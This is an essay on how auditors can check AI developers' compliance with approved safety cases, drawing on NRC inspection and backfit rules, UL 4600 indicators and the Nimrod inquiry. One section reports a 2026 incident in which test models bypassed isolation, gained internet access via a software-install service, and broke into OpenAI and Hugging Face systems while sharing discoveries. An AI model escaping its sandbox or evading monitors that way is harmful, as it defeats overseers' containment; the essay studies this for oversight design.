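1. Did the problem result from the licensee's failure to meet a requirement or standard?
2. Could the licensee reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause, and should it have prevented the problem?

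There is a deficiency only if both answers are yes. A "standard" can be one that the company adopted voluntarily, provided the company intended to meet it. Inspectors may reasonably infer that intent if the company wrote the standard into its own procedures. An AI developer's published framework would fit this description well.

The deficiency is what the company did or failed to do, and the inspector has to distinguish it from the damage that followed. If the air tank's relief valve has stuck, the stuck valve is the degraded condition, and the deficiency might be the owner's failure to test it. Inspectors do not need to fully investigate root causes, but they should name the specific lapse and avoid general complaints about the organisation.

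Suppose the imagined developer reviewed nothing for a whole night because its alert software crashed. If the software had crashed twice before and the company had no backup, the answer to both of the NRC's questions is yes. If a flood had cut off the building and also disabled a reasonable backup, the reviews would still have been late, but the developer might not have been deficient. An AI auditor could use the NRC's test to judge whether a breach reflects bad management, but should record the breach either way. A report that listed only preventable failures would omit the night of the flood, when the reviews were also late. Under the NRC's manual, a violation can occur without a performance deficiency, and the agency may then use its discretion over enforcement.

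The manual also tells inspectors to focus on whether the company met the requirement "in an acceptable manner", not on whether it used a method that the NRC had specifically approved in a general notice to the industry. Similarly, an AI auditor may think two people should look at every alert, but if the approved text requires only a review by trained staff, one trained person is enough. The manual's instruction stops inspectors from turning advice into unofficial requirements, although an inspector with firm preferences could still apply them when deciding what is "acceptable".

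The NRC then grades each deficiency by its safety significance. The lowest grade is minor, and the next is Green, which means very low safety significance. A review panel considers any finding that the inspectors cannot establish as Green. Inspectors screen each example of a problem separately. Violations that interfere with the NRC's ability to regulate, such as giving it incomplete or inaccurate information, go through a different enforcement process with its own severity scale. Only the agency's lawyers can decide that a violation was wilful, using facts its investigators gathered.

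AI auditors could grade in a similar way. A review that came ten minutes late matters less than one that never happened. Altered timestamps would be worse than either, because the auditor could no longer trust the log. Grading requires estimating how much harm a lapse could have done, which brings some judgement of risk back into the check. But the grader measures a departure from the approved requirement and does not have to decide whether the requirement was strict enough.

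### How far a review of an AI developer goes

Homewood and colleagues combine their options into three levels of ambition, and companies can mix them. Where a state law requires an outside audit, the law may settle some of these choices.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several specialists |
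| Access | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, and staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Method | Grade the framework as worded | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result; a summary report for key outsiders | A summary report; detailed results for key outsiders |
| Response to a breach | Delay nothing | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until key areas comply |
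| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The mixed teams make up for gaps in expertise. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four high on compliance reviews and low on knowledge of AI, and rate evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research the other way round. They think leading companies commissioning a first review could reach the minimalist and more ambitious levels.

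A minimalist review of the imagined developer would provide almost no evidence about the one-hour requirement. The reviewers would see a review team on an organisation chart but no timestamps, and the public would learn only that a review had taken place. The more ambitious level would catch a team that had never heard of the requirement, but only the comprehensive level includes the logs.

Even then the company keeps a lot of control. It chooses and usually pays the reviewer, who may want to keep a large client. Under Homewood and colleagues' proposal, it could also choose which findings it agrees with and delay releases only for those. It may then find it easier to disagree with a finding than to fix the problem.

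Developers have promised very different amounts of outside checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores their commitments to external audit as percentages. The technology company G42 scored 90 per cent for promising annual audits of compliance with its framework, along with expert advice on its assessments. Anthropic scored 75 per cent and OpenAI 50 per cent. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10 per cent for mentioning that they might use outside experts without committing to independent audits.

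Anthropic separates a compliance check from a review of its risk reasoning more clearly than most companies do. About once a year it commissions a third party to assess whether it kept its main procedural commitments, and it limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". One of these commitments is to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. A procedural reviewer could check that the report came out on time without judging whether the safeguards it describes work.

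Anthropic also plans outside reviews of the risk reports themselves, in which experts comment publicly on the reasoning and say where they disagree. It must complete one only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, asks for one, or if a report both covers models past the company's threshold for automating AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. These reviewers examine the merits, but unlike a merits tribunal, they cannot replace the decision. The chief executive and another senior official decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

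*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits with a wider scope, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The audits would look at the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the overall risk. For example, the imagined developer might review every alert from its public product on time but have no monitor on an internal research agent with far wider permissions.

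The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What could still go undetected | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
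| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to the system's internals; safety cases; decision records; sample logs; interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

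The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to the paper, auditors could not yet perform AAL-3 or AAL-4 audits as of January 2026. An auditor at AAL-1 largely takes the company's statements at face value, so checking a sample of records against the one-hour requirement needs at least AAL-2. An AAL-2 audit would cost far more than reading 59 records, because it examines much more than those records.

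A higher assurance level makes a finding more certain but does not widen the audit's scope, which depends on what the auditor compares the company against. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors use regulations, the company's own policies and industry best practice. Checks against regulations or company policies are compliance checks, but checks against best practice go further because they can include standards that nobody approved for that company.

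The paper also recommends letting auditors choose their own measures and pass marks, and widen the scope as problems emerge, because a company can formally meet a narrow set of commitments while leaving serious risks unexamined. That is a good reason to let auditors look further, but a pass mark the auditor chose afterwards is a poor basis for a finding of non-compliance, because the company could not have known about it. One engagement can include both the compliance check and the wider investigation if the report keeps their results under separate headings.

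### Wording the conclusion

An auditor can reach four conclusions about a requirement or a concern.

| Conclusion | When it applies | In the one-hour example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The evidence reaches the standard that the auditor fixed in advance | No late reviews in a random sample of 59 |
| Not met | The evidence shows a breach | Seven or more late reviews in 59 |
| Cannot be determined | The evidence is too thin, or the wording too unclear, to decide | One to six late reviews in 59, or no access to the log |
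| Concern outside scope | Something may be unsafe, but no requirement covers it | The monitor misses dangerous actions that an agent splits into steps |

The NRC has procedures for two of these situations. If inspectors have to leave before they receive enough information to decide whether there is a deficiency or violation, they open an "unresolved item" and close it later. They may not use one to put off grading a finding. If inspectors see a danger not covered by any requirement or any standard the licensee has accepted, they raise it with their managers, who can consider imposing a new requirement through the agency's backfit procedure. The licensee does not receive a finding for it.

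Auditors should always publish the number of requirements whose status they could not determine. If a developer met 30 of 40 requirements and the auditor could not decide on the other 10, "no breaches found" would be true but misleading. That summary would also make a developer with vague commitments or poor records look better than one whose records were good enough to reveal a breach.

A reader who sees only the word "compliant" may take it to mean "safe". An auditor can prevent this by putting the limits of the check in the conclusion itself, for example:

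> The developer met the one-hour review requirement in version 3 of its safety case between 1 January and 30 June 2026. The auditor read 59 flagged actions, chosen at random from the 8,000 in the log, and found no late reviews. If the developer had reviewed fewer than 95 per cent on time, the chance of this result would have been below 5 per cent. The auditor did not assess whether one hour is soon enough, whether the monitor flags every dangerous action, or whether the AI system is safe. The auditor has sent one concern about the monitor to the body that approved the safety case. This conclusion does not cover any period after a change to the monitor, the review team or the requirement.

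The last sentence follows a recommendation in *Frontier AI Auditing* that each conclusion should state the conditions it depends on and expire when those conditions change. Developers can change an AI system's settings within days of an audit, so a conclusion without conditions may soon describe a system that is no longer in use.

Most people will see only a summary, which the developer may write. The paper suggests that the auditor should attest that any published summary is fair. The auditor could refuse to attest to a summary that kept the first sentence of the model wording but dropped the fourth.

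## Checking the assumptions in a safety case

The developer in the last example had promised to review alerts within an hour, so the auditor could hold it to that promise. A safety case also contains statements that nobody promised to keep true. Suppose the same developer's approved case includes an estimate of how often its AI agents will do serious damage. It assumes that agents will attempt something dangerous twice a year on average, that the monitor will detect 95 per cent of these attempts in time to stop them, and that an undetected attempt has a 10 per cent chance of doing serious harm. The expected number of serious incidents a year is then

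2 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.01,

and the approver accepted a limit of 0.02, or one every 50 years.

An auditor who finds that one of these numbers is wrong has learned something important about the risk, but the developer may not have broken any requirement.

### Three kinds of assumption

An auditor can sort most assumptions by asking two questions. The first is whether the approved text obliges the developer to keep the statement true. If it does, the statement is a condition, and the auditor can check it like any other requirement. If it does not, the second question is whether an observation could show the statement to be false. If one could, the statement is an accepted fact, which the approver took as true on the evidence available. Anyone may later notice that it is false, but the auditor may not reconsider whether the approver should have accepted it. The remaining assumptions are choices,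 such as a risk limit or a calculation method, and only a merits review can reconsider them.

| Kind | In the air tank's case | In the AI developer's case | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Nobody fits a more powerful compressor | Agents run only on computers with no internet access | Check it, and record a breach |
| Accepted fact | The regulator sticks about once in ten years | Agents make about two dangerous attempts a year | Report evidence that it is wrong |
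| Choice | A 1 in 10,000 chance of a burst is low enough | 0.02 serious incidents a year is low enough | Take it as given |

How a statement is classified depends on the approved text. For example, "Agents make about two attempts a year" is an accepted fact if the case gives it only as an estimate. If the approved text also requires the developer to count attempts and respond when the count rises, the statement supports a condition.

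Some assumptions have to be split because they combine accepted facts with conditions or choices. One example is the assumption that the air tank's switch and valve never fail from the same cause. Oil from the compressor could foul both, but the owner can prevent this with a filter. If the approved case requires a clean filter, an inspector can check it, while the claim that no other common cause exists remains an accepted fact. The monitor's 95 per cent detection rate has three parts. The score it achieved before approval is an accepted fact, any duty to maintain that score is a condition, and the selection of simulated attempts used to test it is a choice.

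The 10 per cent chance that an undetected attempt causes harm belongs with the choices until somebody finds a way to measure it, perhaps by staging undetected attempts in a copy of the system. Observations could in principle refute the figure, but on the case's own figures an undetected attempt happens only once in ten years. Collecting 30 of them, enough to expect three harmful ones, would take 300 years. For now the figure is somebody's judgement, and an auditor who replaced it with 20 per cent would be making another judgement with no better evidence.

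The rusting wall of the air tank does not fit any row. The approved argument works only if the steel is sound, but nobody wrote that down, so nobody accepted the assumption or promised to keep it true. If auditors could treat unwritten assumptions as implied conditions and record breaches of them, they could turn almost any worry into a requirement, because every safety case depends on a huge number of unstated assumptions, for instance that the building is not on fire. Other law may cover the rust, as Britain's separate rules on structural integrity do offshore. Otherwise the rust shows a defect in the safety case, not a breach by the owner.

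Koopman and Kane (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the engineering side in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*. They explain that under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, anything related to safety belongs in the safety case, and whatever the case leaves out is by definition unrelated to safety. This rule is a useful discipline for the people writing the case, but it would be dangerous for an inspector looking at rust to take it literally.

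### Six attempts instead of two

In the year after approval, the developer's staff confirm six dangerous attempts. Putting that number into the approved formula gives

6 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.03,

which is one and a half times the limit.

Six attempts could be bad luck. If they happen independently and at a steady average rate, the count follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the chance of six or more in a year when the true average is 2 is

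1 − e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2²/2! + 2³/3! + 2⁴/4! + 2⁵/5!) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 per cent. The auditor can fairly conclude that the rate is probably above 2. It is harder to conclude that the risk is above the limit. The formula reaches 0.02 at four attempts a year, and a developer whose true rate was exactly 4 would still see six or more attempts in about 21 per cent of years. So the count is good evidence against the assumption and fairly weak evidence that the developer has passed the limit.

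The finding an auditor may record depends on the approved text. Suppose the text made the attempt rate a monitored condition, requiring the developer to count attempts and tell the approver within 30 days if the count reached six. If the developer did that, it complied, even though attempts had tripled. If it counted six and did not tell the approver, or never counted, the auditor records that it did not meet the requirement. The approver could also have set a ceiling of, say, five attempts in any year, which would make the sixth a breach in itself. A ceiling suits attempts the developer can influence through training or by running fewer agents, but it is less suitable for attacks by outsiders, which the developer may have done nothing to cause.

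If the case gave the two attempts only as an estimate, the developer has not broken any requirement. The auditor may report the count, the 1.7 per cent and the recalculated 0.03 as a concern outside scope, and send them to the approver. The auditor should not write that the developer "exceeded the approved risk limit", because the approver used the limit to judge the case and did not instruct the developer to keep measuring itself against it.

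The approval stands after either result. The auditor has no power to withdraw it, and the evidence does not determine what should happen next. The approver could demand a monitor that detects 97 per cent of attempts, which would bring the figure down to 0.018 even at six attempts a year. It could also restrict what the agents may do, wait for a second year of data, or accept 0.03. Each of these options requires a new judgement about risk. Meanwhile, the developer must still comply with the one-hour review and every other requirement. An approver who wants a more drastic response can write it into the approval beforehand, for example by requiring the developer to switch the agents off at the tenth attempt. The developer would then have to do so whatever the auditor thinks of the risk.

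The count needs checking, because staff can only confirm attempts that somebody noticed. Six noticed attempts mean slightly more than six in total if the monitor really detects 95 per cent, but probably about twelve if it detects only half. In the second case, the six that got through would bring the expected harm to 0.6 serious incidents a year, 30 times the limit. The log would look the same in both cases. An auditor who has the count but no recent test of the monitor, such as one using planted actions, therefore cannot rely much on either 0.03 or 0.01.

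### Indicators with thresholds

Approvers need to choose in advance which numbers the developer must watch and how large a change matters. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. Koopman and Kane define such an indicator as a measurement paired with a threshold and tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false. For example, the finding that a camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians is not an indicator until somebody has worked out how many misses the rest of the car can tolerate.

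Under their definition, a tripped indicator shows a fault in the argument, not necessarily misconduct by the company. Whoever wrote the case overlooked something or trusted an assumption too much, and should update the argument. Any misconduct would lie in failing to collect the data or to act on them. An auditor can therefore check an indicator without deciding whether the original estimate was sensible.

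Serious incidents are too rare to serve as the AI developer's indicator. At 0.01 a year, the chance of seeing at least one in a decade is about 10 per cent, and at 0.03 it is still only 26 per cent. UL 4600 distinguishes such lagging indicators, which record harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which warn of harm beforehand. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), the standard does not accept reliance on lagging indicators alone. Attempts are a leading indicator, and in this example there are 200 of them for every expected incident.

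Somebody still has to choose the threshold. The table gives the chance that an alarm goes off in a single year.

| Alarm when the year's count reaches | True rate 2 (as assumed) | True rate 4 (at the limit) | True rate 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 76% | 94% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 85% |
| 6 | 2% | 21% | 55% |

An alarm at three would go off in about a third of years even if the assumption were true, and people would soon learn to ignore it. An alarm at six would almost never go off falsely, but it would miss nearly half the years in which the rate had tripled. The approver has to decide how many false alarms to accept, and that is a choice about risk, which the auditor then takes as given. Koopman and Kane make a related point about a fleet of cars with a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. One such incident does not necessarily invalidate the safety case, because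 it may be the one the budget allows. The company has to look at the whole fleet's history to see whether there is a trend.

Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for Volkswagen companies, list ways in which indicators can fail even when the company runs them honestly. A claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, because the indicator catches only some of the ways the claim could be wrong. A large safety case has too many claims for indicators to cover them all. An alarm may also come too late to prevent the loss. Ratiu and colleagues suggest a second layer of indicators to monitor the first, including one that would go off if a serious loss happened while all the lower-level indicators were normal. If the imagined developer had a serious incident in a year with two attempts and a good monitor score, that would suggest the formula has left something out.

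A monitor can also be wrong about what it is monitoring. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) deals with software that engineers have proved correct on the assumption that its surroundings behave in a certain way. Engineers can't confirm that assumption until they know where the software will run, so they add a monitor that checks it during use. Data usually reach the program through a library of standard code that may change their format, so engineers must also prove, before deployment, that an alarm from the monitor corresponds to a real violation. An auditor of AI agents can't prove much about what counts as a dangerous attempt, but can compare a sample of the monitor's verdicts with those of human reviewers as a modest substitute.

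### Safety cases that change with the data

Some engineers want the argument itself to change in response to the data. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed this in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes a conventional safety case as establishing enough confidence to approve a system for service. On that view, the argument should not need frequent updates, and having to change it after the system enters service suggests that it was invalid from the start. In the dynamic version, engineers expect changes and feed operational data back into the argument.

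*Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for wanting this in systems such as convoys of self-driving vehicles or fleets of cooperating robots. These systems can rearrange themselves during operation in too many ways for engineers to assess every arrangement beforehand.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a way to do the updating. Engineers leave placeholders in the argument for claims that can be confirmed only in operation. Monitors then check the assumptions behind those claims, such as assumptions about sensor data, and other software keeps a numerical confidence score for each goal. As results come in, the system strengthens or weakens a claim, or marks it as unsettled again. Few people have tried this kind of updating outside research. *Towards Dynamic Safety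 Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea to robots that work beside people, notes that practical applications "remain scarce".

If software can change a safety case automatically, it is no longer obvious to an auditor what the approver approved. Suppose the imagined developer's software replaces the assumed two attempts with the observed six and displays 0.03. This helps the approver, who can see the problem the same day. But suppose the software may also revise the chance of harm, and it lowers the figure from 10 per cent to 5 after a new test. The display would now read 0.015, comfortably inside the limit, although nobody with authority had reviewed the new 5 per cent figure.

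One solution is to approve the updating rule along with the argument. The rule would name the inputs that may change and the data that may change them, set the limit, and require a human decision for anything else. The auditor can then check that the developer followed the rule and kept a copy of each version. This works for inputs that the developer can count, such as attempts, but not for inputs that rest on judgement, which are often the most important.

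Automatic updating also has to deal with what *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* calls a "ripple effect", in which one change forces others elsewhere in the argument. If agents make six attempts a year instead of two, they may have learned something new, and the old detection score may no longer apply to them. Updating only the attempt rate could then give a precise but wrong answer.

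### The isolation assumption in July 2026

A failure at OpenAI shows that a company can have evidence against an assumption and still not use it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products because the tests were meant to show what they could do, so a safety case for such tests would have to rely heavily on isolation.

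Isolation is a condition, since the developer builds it and can test it, but a weak test can miss a gap. OpenAI had disabled internet access for many of the agents but let them use an internal service for installing software, and that service had a limited internet connection. An auditor who tried to open a website from inside one of the agents' isolated computers might well have recorded a pass without finding that connection.

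According to OpenAI, an agent first obtained unintended internet access on 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. The people who dealt with an outage of the same service in early July did not learn of its significance, and the tests resumed once they had rebuilt the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. In UL 4600's terms, somebody saw the claim become false and no adequate response followed. An auditor can test for this by choosing a past alert and tracing who received it and what they did.

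The agents also behaved in ways that few safety case writers would have thought to cover. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. It would have been easy to assume that an agent would give up on an impossible task, but an auditor could not have recorded a breach of that assumption unless someone had written it down. Agents with separate tasks also shared their discoveries, so one agent's success made the next one's more likely. A formula like the one above, which treats attempts as independent, would understate the risk here.

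OpenAI brought in outside investigators and set their scope. Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window was sensible for studying how the agents carried out the attack, but it left out late May, which matters more for judging whether the company was checking its own isolation. OpenAI disclosed the earlier signs itself, but a company that wanted to hide them could have chosen the same window.

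### What the Nimrod's safety case got wrong

A well-known British example illustrates the objection that clean reports can make a bad safety case seem more credible. On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. An independent adviser had signed off the aircraft's safety case.

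*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the executive summary of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), in which Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work and left 40 per cent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Fire from a hot air duct, the hazard that destroyed XV230, had both labels. The Ministry of Defence's project team completed the work and rated that hazard "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not.

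Haddon-Cave found that these errors rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This unstated assumption was especially harmful because it made the rest of the work look like paperwork. The flying record was poor evidence of safety, since a fatal fault that occurs once in ten years on average has about a one in twenty chance of not occurring in 30 years. The aircraft had also changed during that time. He considered an overflow during air-to-air refuelling the most likely source of the fuel, and British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling modification only in about 1989. Roughly the first 20 years of flying therefore gave very little evidence about the danger it added.

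QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not catch any of this. It sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions there, and then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports.

Part of this disaster was a failure to check compliance. Anyone who had compared the reports with a list of required contents would have seen how many hazards were still open, and could have challenged the reports without having a view about aircraft fires. But the objection still holds for the period after the sign-off. An auditor who arrived in 2006 would have found a completed case that listed the fatal hazard as tolerable. There was no further control to check, so the auditor could have issued a clean report.

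The pattern extended beyond the Nimrod. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave complained that audits of safety cases tend to examine process rather than substance. He quoted evidence that a former railway inspector had given years earlier to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. The inspector said that auditors chased paper trails, perhaps because they thought their job was purely to check compliance with the accepted case, and that the question of whether the case itself was adequate was "seldom asked".

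### The duty to pass on concerns

One reply is to have auditors base their findings only on the approved requirements, but oblige them to pass on any serious concern that falls outside those requirements. Haddon-Cave worked under something like this rule. His task was to explain a past accident, but his terms of reference called for an immediate interim report if he found anything affecting the fleet's current airworthiness. He never needed to issue one. An auditor would similarly send an urgent concern at once and a less urgent one with the final report, in each case to somebody who can reconsider the approval.

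The duty needs a threshold, or it becomes a merits review. A reasonable threshold would cover new facts that contradict the safety case and dangers that the case does not address. The six attempts and the rust would both meet it. The auditor's opinion that 0.02 incidents a year is too many would not, because the approver already considered that question and no new fact bears on it. An auditor who wants to do more than refer a concern may be tempted to interpret a requirement too broadly so that it covers the danger.

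This duty would have helped with the Nimrod only if somebody had been looking for hazards. An adviser who has not read the reports has no concerns to pass on, and an auditor who samples maintenance logs may never open the bay where the fuel collects. The duty makes auditors less likely to stay silent about known dangers, but does much less about unknown ones. Those need a separate review of whether the safety case is adequate, by people with the time and skill to examine it in detail.

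Auditors should also be able to write to somebody who did not sign the case. A concern about the Nimrod's hot duct would naturally have gone to the project team, which had rated the hazard tolerable and had reason to defend that rating. At OpenAI, the people who noticed the agents' activity in May and the people who could have acted on it in July were in different parts of the company. The Ministry of Defence moved in this direction after the Nimrod Review, accepting 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including one for an independent Military Airworthiness Authority (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review* statement, 2009).

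A written duty is also easy to ignore. *Airworthiness delegation*, a web page hostile to the review, reproduces a letter in which a senior RAF officer told a subordinate to act immediately on anything that cast doubt on an aircraft's safety, and to keep him informed of significant matters. If the letter is genuine and typical, the ministry had already put the right duty in writing. Yet fuel leaks on the Nimrod dated from the 1970s, and Haddon-Cave found that people had come to regard them as normal.

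Auditors who fear blame may also report every doubt they have, leaving the approver to find a serious problem, such as a rusting tank, among a hundred complaints about formatting. Haddon-Cave made the same criticism of safety cases that give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. It would help to ask auditors to rank their concerns and give evidence for each.

After the auditor sends the concern, the approver may disagree or take months to decide, and the tank stays under pressure in the meantime. If the tank could burst tomorrow, the auditor needs to reach somebody who can stop the compressor today.

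## When a compliance check becomes a second judgement of the risk

An auditor who finds rust on the air tank should report it to the approver and leave the approved limit alone. Some auditors instead decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and record that judgement as a finding of non-compliance. An NRC rule limits the agency's own power to do this. NRC staff applied the rule to two similar disputes, one at the Hatch plant and one at Byron and Braidwood, and the appeals had opposite outcomes.

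### Why checkers start judging the risk

Hindsight is one reason a compliance check can become a second judgement of the risk. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) gave volunteers a case about a city that could pay for a precaution against a river flooding someone's property. One group read the evidence as if at an administrative hearing before any flood, and decided whether the city should take the precaution. Another group read parallel material as if at a trial after a flood, and decided whether the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

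Only 24 per cent of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57 per cent of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. The second group also thought the flood had been more likely. A third group read the trial version with extra instructions meant to counteract hindsight, but the instructions made no significant difference.

Some of that shift can be reasonable, because an accident is evidence about the risk. Suppose the official who approved the air tank was 95 per cent sure that the switch and the valve fail independently, which gives a burst risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, and thought there was a 5 per cent chance that oil could foul both, which gives 1 in 1,000. The overall risk was then

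0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00006,

which is inside the limit of 0.0001. If the tank bursts in its first year, the chance that oil was the problem rises from 5 per cent to about 84 per cent, and the estimated risk for an identical tank next door rises to about 0.0008, eight times the limit. An inspector who wants the second tank shut down is right. An inspector who concludes that the official should have refused the first one is wrong, because the official did not have that evidence.

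Neither of the nuclear disputes followed an accident, so hindsight of this kind doesn't explain them. In both, NRC engineers re-examined an analysis that colleagues had approved years earlier and thought it inadequate. Anyone who can check whether a company followed a valve analysis can usually also judge whether the analysis was any good. At the NRC, the office that approves changes to a plant's licence also decides whether to order the plant to change, so the same kind of specialist does both jobs. Homewood and colleagues want reviewers of AI developers to combine audit skills with knowledge of AI. Auditors who know more about AI will more often have an opinion about whether the approver was right.

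When a requirement is loosely worded, that opinion can affect the findings. Suppose the imagined AI developer's safety case requires "trained staff" to review alerts, and the first auditor accepts a two-day course. Three years later a new auditor, who has seen longer courses elsewhere, records that the staff are untrained. Neither the wording nor the course has changed, so the second auditor has made a new requirement and presented it as a finding about the old one.

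### The NRC's backfit rule

The NRC calls a change that it imposes on an approved plant a backfit. Section 50.109 of its rules covers changes to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation. The cause can be a new regulation, or a staff position on what the existing regulations mean, if that position is new or differs from the one that applied before. An inspector who demands a new pump because they read an unchanged rule more strictly than a predecessor did is therefore proposing a backfit.

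Before imposing a backfit, the staff normally have to show that it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost. Suppose the official now wants the air tank to have a second relief valve, which costs $5,000 and fails independently one time in a hundred. It would cut the chance of a burst from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 10 million, avoiding about 0.0002 bursts over 20 years. If a burst would do $10 million of harm, the valve would prevent about $2,000 of expected harm. That is less than the valve costs, so the official can't require it.

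The staff can skip this analysis if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the minimum level of safety that the NRC must ensure. The NRC cannot consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires. A federal appeals court struck down the 1985 version of the backfit rule in 1987 because it could have let the NRC do so, and upheld the corrected version in 1989.

The staff can also skip the analysis if the change is "necessary to bring a facility into compliance" with its licence, with the NRC's rules or orders, or with the company's own written commitments. If the approved case for the air tank had always required two valves and the owner had fitted only one, the official could order the second without working out what it was worth. The staff must still write an evaluation explaining why the exception applies.

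Without some limit, this exception would cancel the rule, because the staff could adopt a stricter reading of a regulation, announce that the plant did not comply with it, and order the change without any analysis. In the notice that accompanied the 1985 rule, the commissioners wrote that the exception was for companies that had missed "known and established standards" through "omission or mistake of fact". They added that "new or modified interpretations of what constitutes compliance" fell outside it and needed the full analysis.

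The current administration has ordered the NRC to rewrite most of its rules, but so far the backfit rule appears to have survived. Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, gave the agency until 23 November 2026 to finish. None of the rulemakings listed in the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* has backfitting in its title, and an April notice issued under the order (NRC, 2026) still included a section headed "Backfitting and Issue Finality". The rule could still change, however. According to Power Magazine, a proposal of 1 July 2026 combines 17 measures and would amend eight parts of the regulations, including Part 50, which contains the backfit rule.

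### Hatch: an approval that overlooked a rule

Edwin I. Hatch is a two-reactor nuclear plant run by Southern. Its safety equipment normally runs on grid power. If the grid voltage drops too far, motors and control circuits may not work properly, so relays are supposed to disconnect the equipment from the grid and switch it to the plant's diesel generators.

In 1982 the NRC approved settings for these relays because calculations showed that they protected all the equipment. In 1991 NRC inspectors made new calculations and found that the relays would trip too late to protect some of it. The company kept the settings and proposed an alarm that would sound at a higher voltage, after which the operators would act by hand. If they could not restore the voltage within an hour, they would begin an orderly shutdown. The NRC approved this in February 1995.

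After an inspection in 2009, the staff changed their view, and in May 2011 they reported that the 1995 approval had been an error. They invoked the compliance exception. Southern appealed to the NRC's regional office and then to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, who asked a panel to examine the case.

*Backfit Appeal Panel Response Associated with Component Design Bases Inspection* (Holian, Biggins and Andersen, 2012) upheld the staff. NRC rule 50.55a(h)(2) incorporates a 1971 engineering standard that requires a protection system to start automatically. The system must also have a manual control, but operators cannot substitute for the automatic one. In 1995 the staff had treated automatic protection as only a staff position, set out in a 1977 letter to the industry, and had approved a "deviation" from the letter. Nobody had compared the arrangement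 with the rule or applied for an exemption from it, and only an exemption could have made the arrangement lawful.

Southern argued that the 1995 reviewers had knowingly approved the plant after examining the particular conditions on the Southern electric system, weighing the risk and finding that the plant complied. It said the 2011 staff simply disagreed with them. The panel replied that even if the reviewers had considered every fact, they had overlooked the rule. The panel also found no sign that the NRC had reinterpreted the requirement for automatic protection since adopting it.

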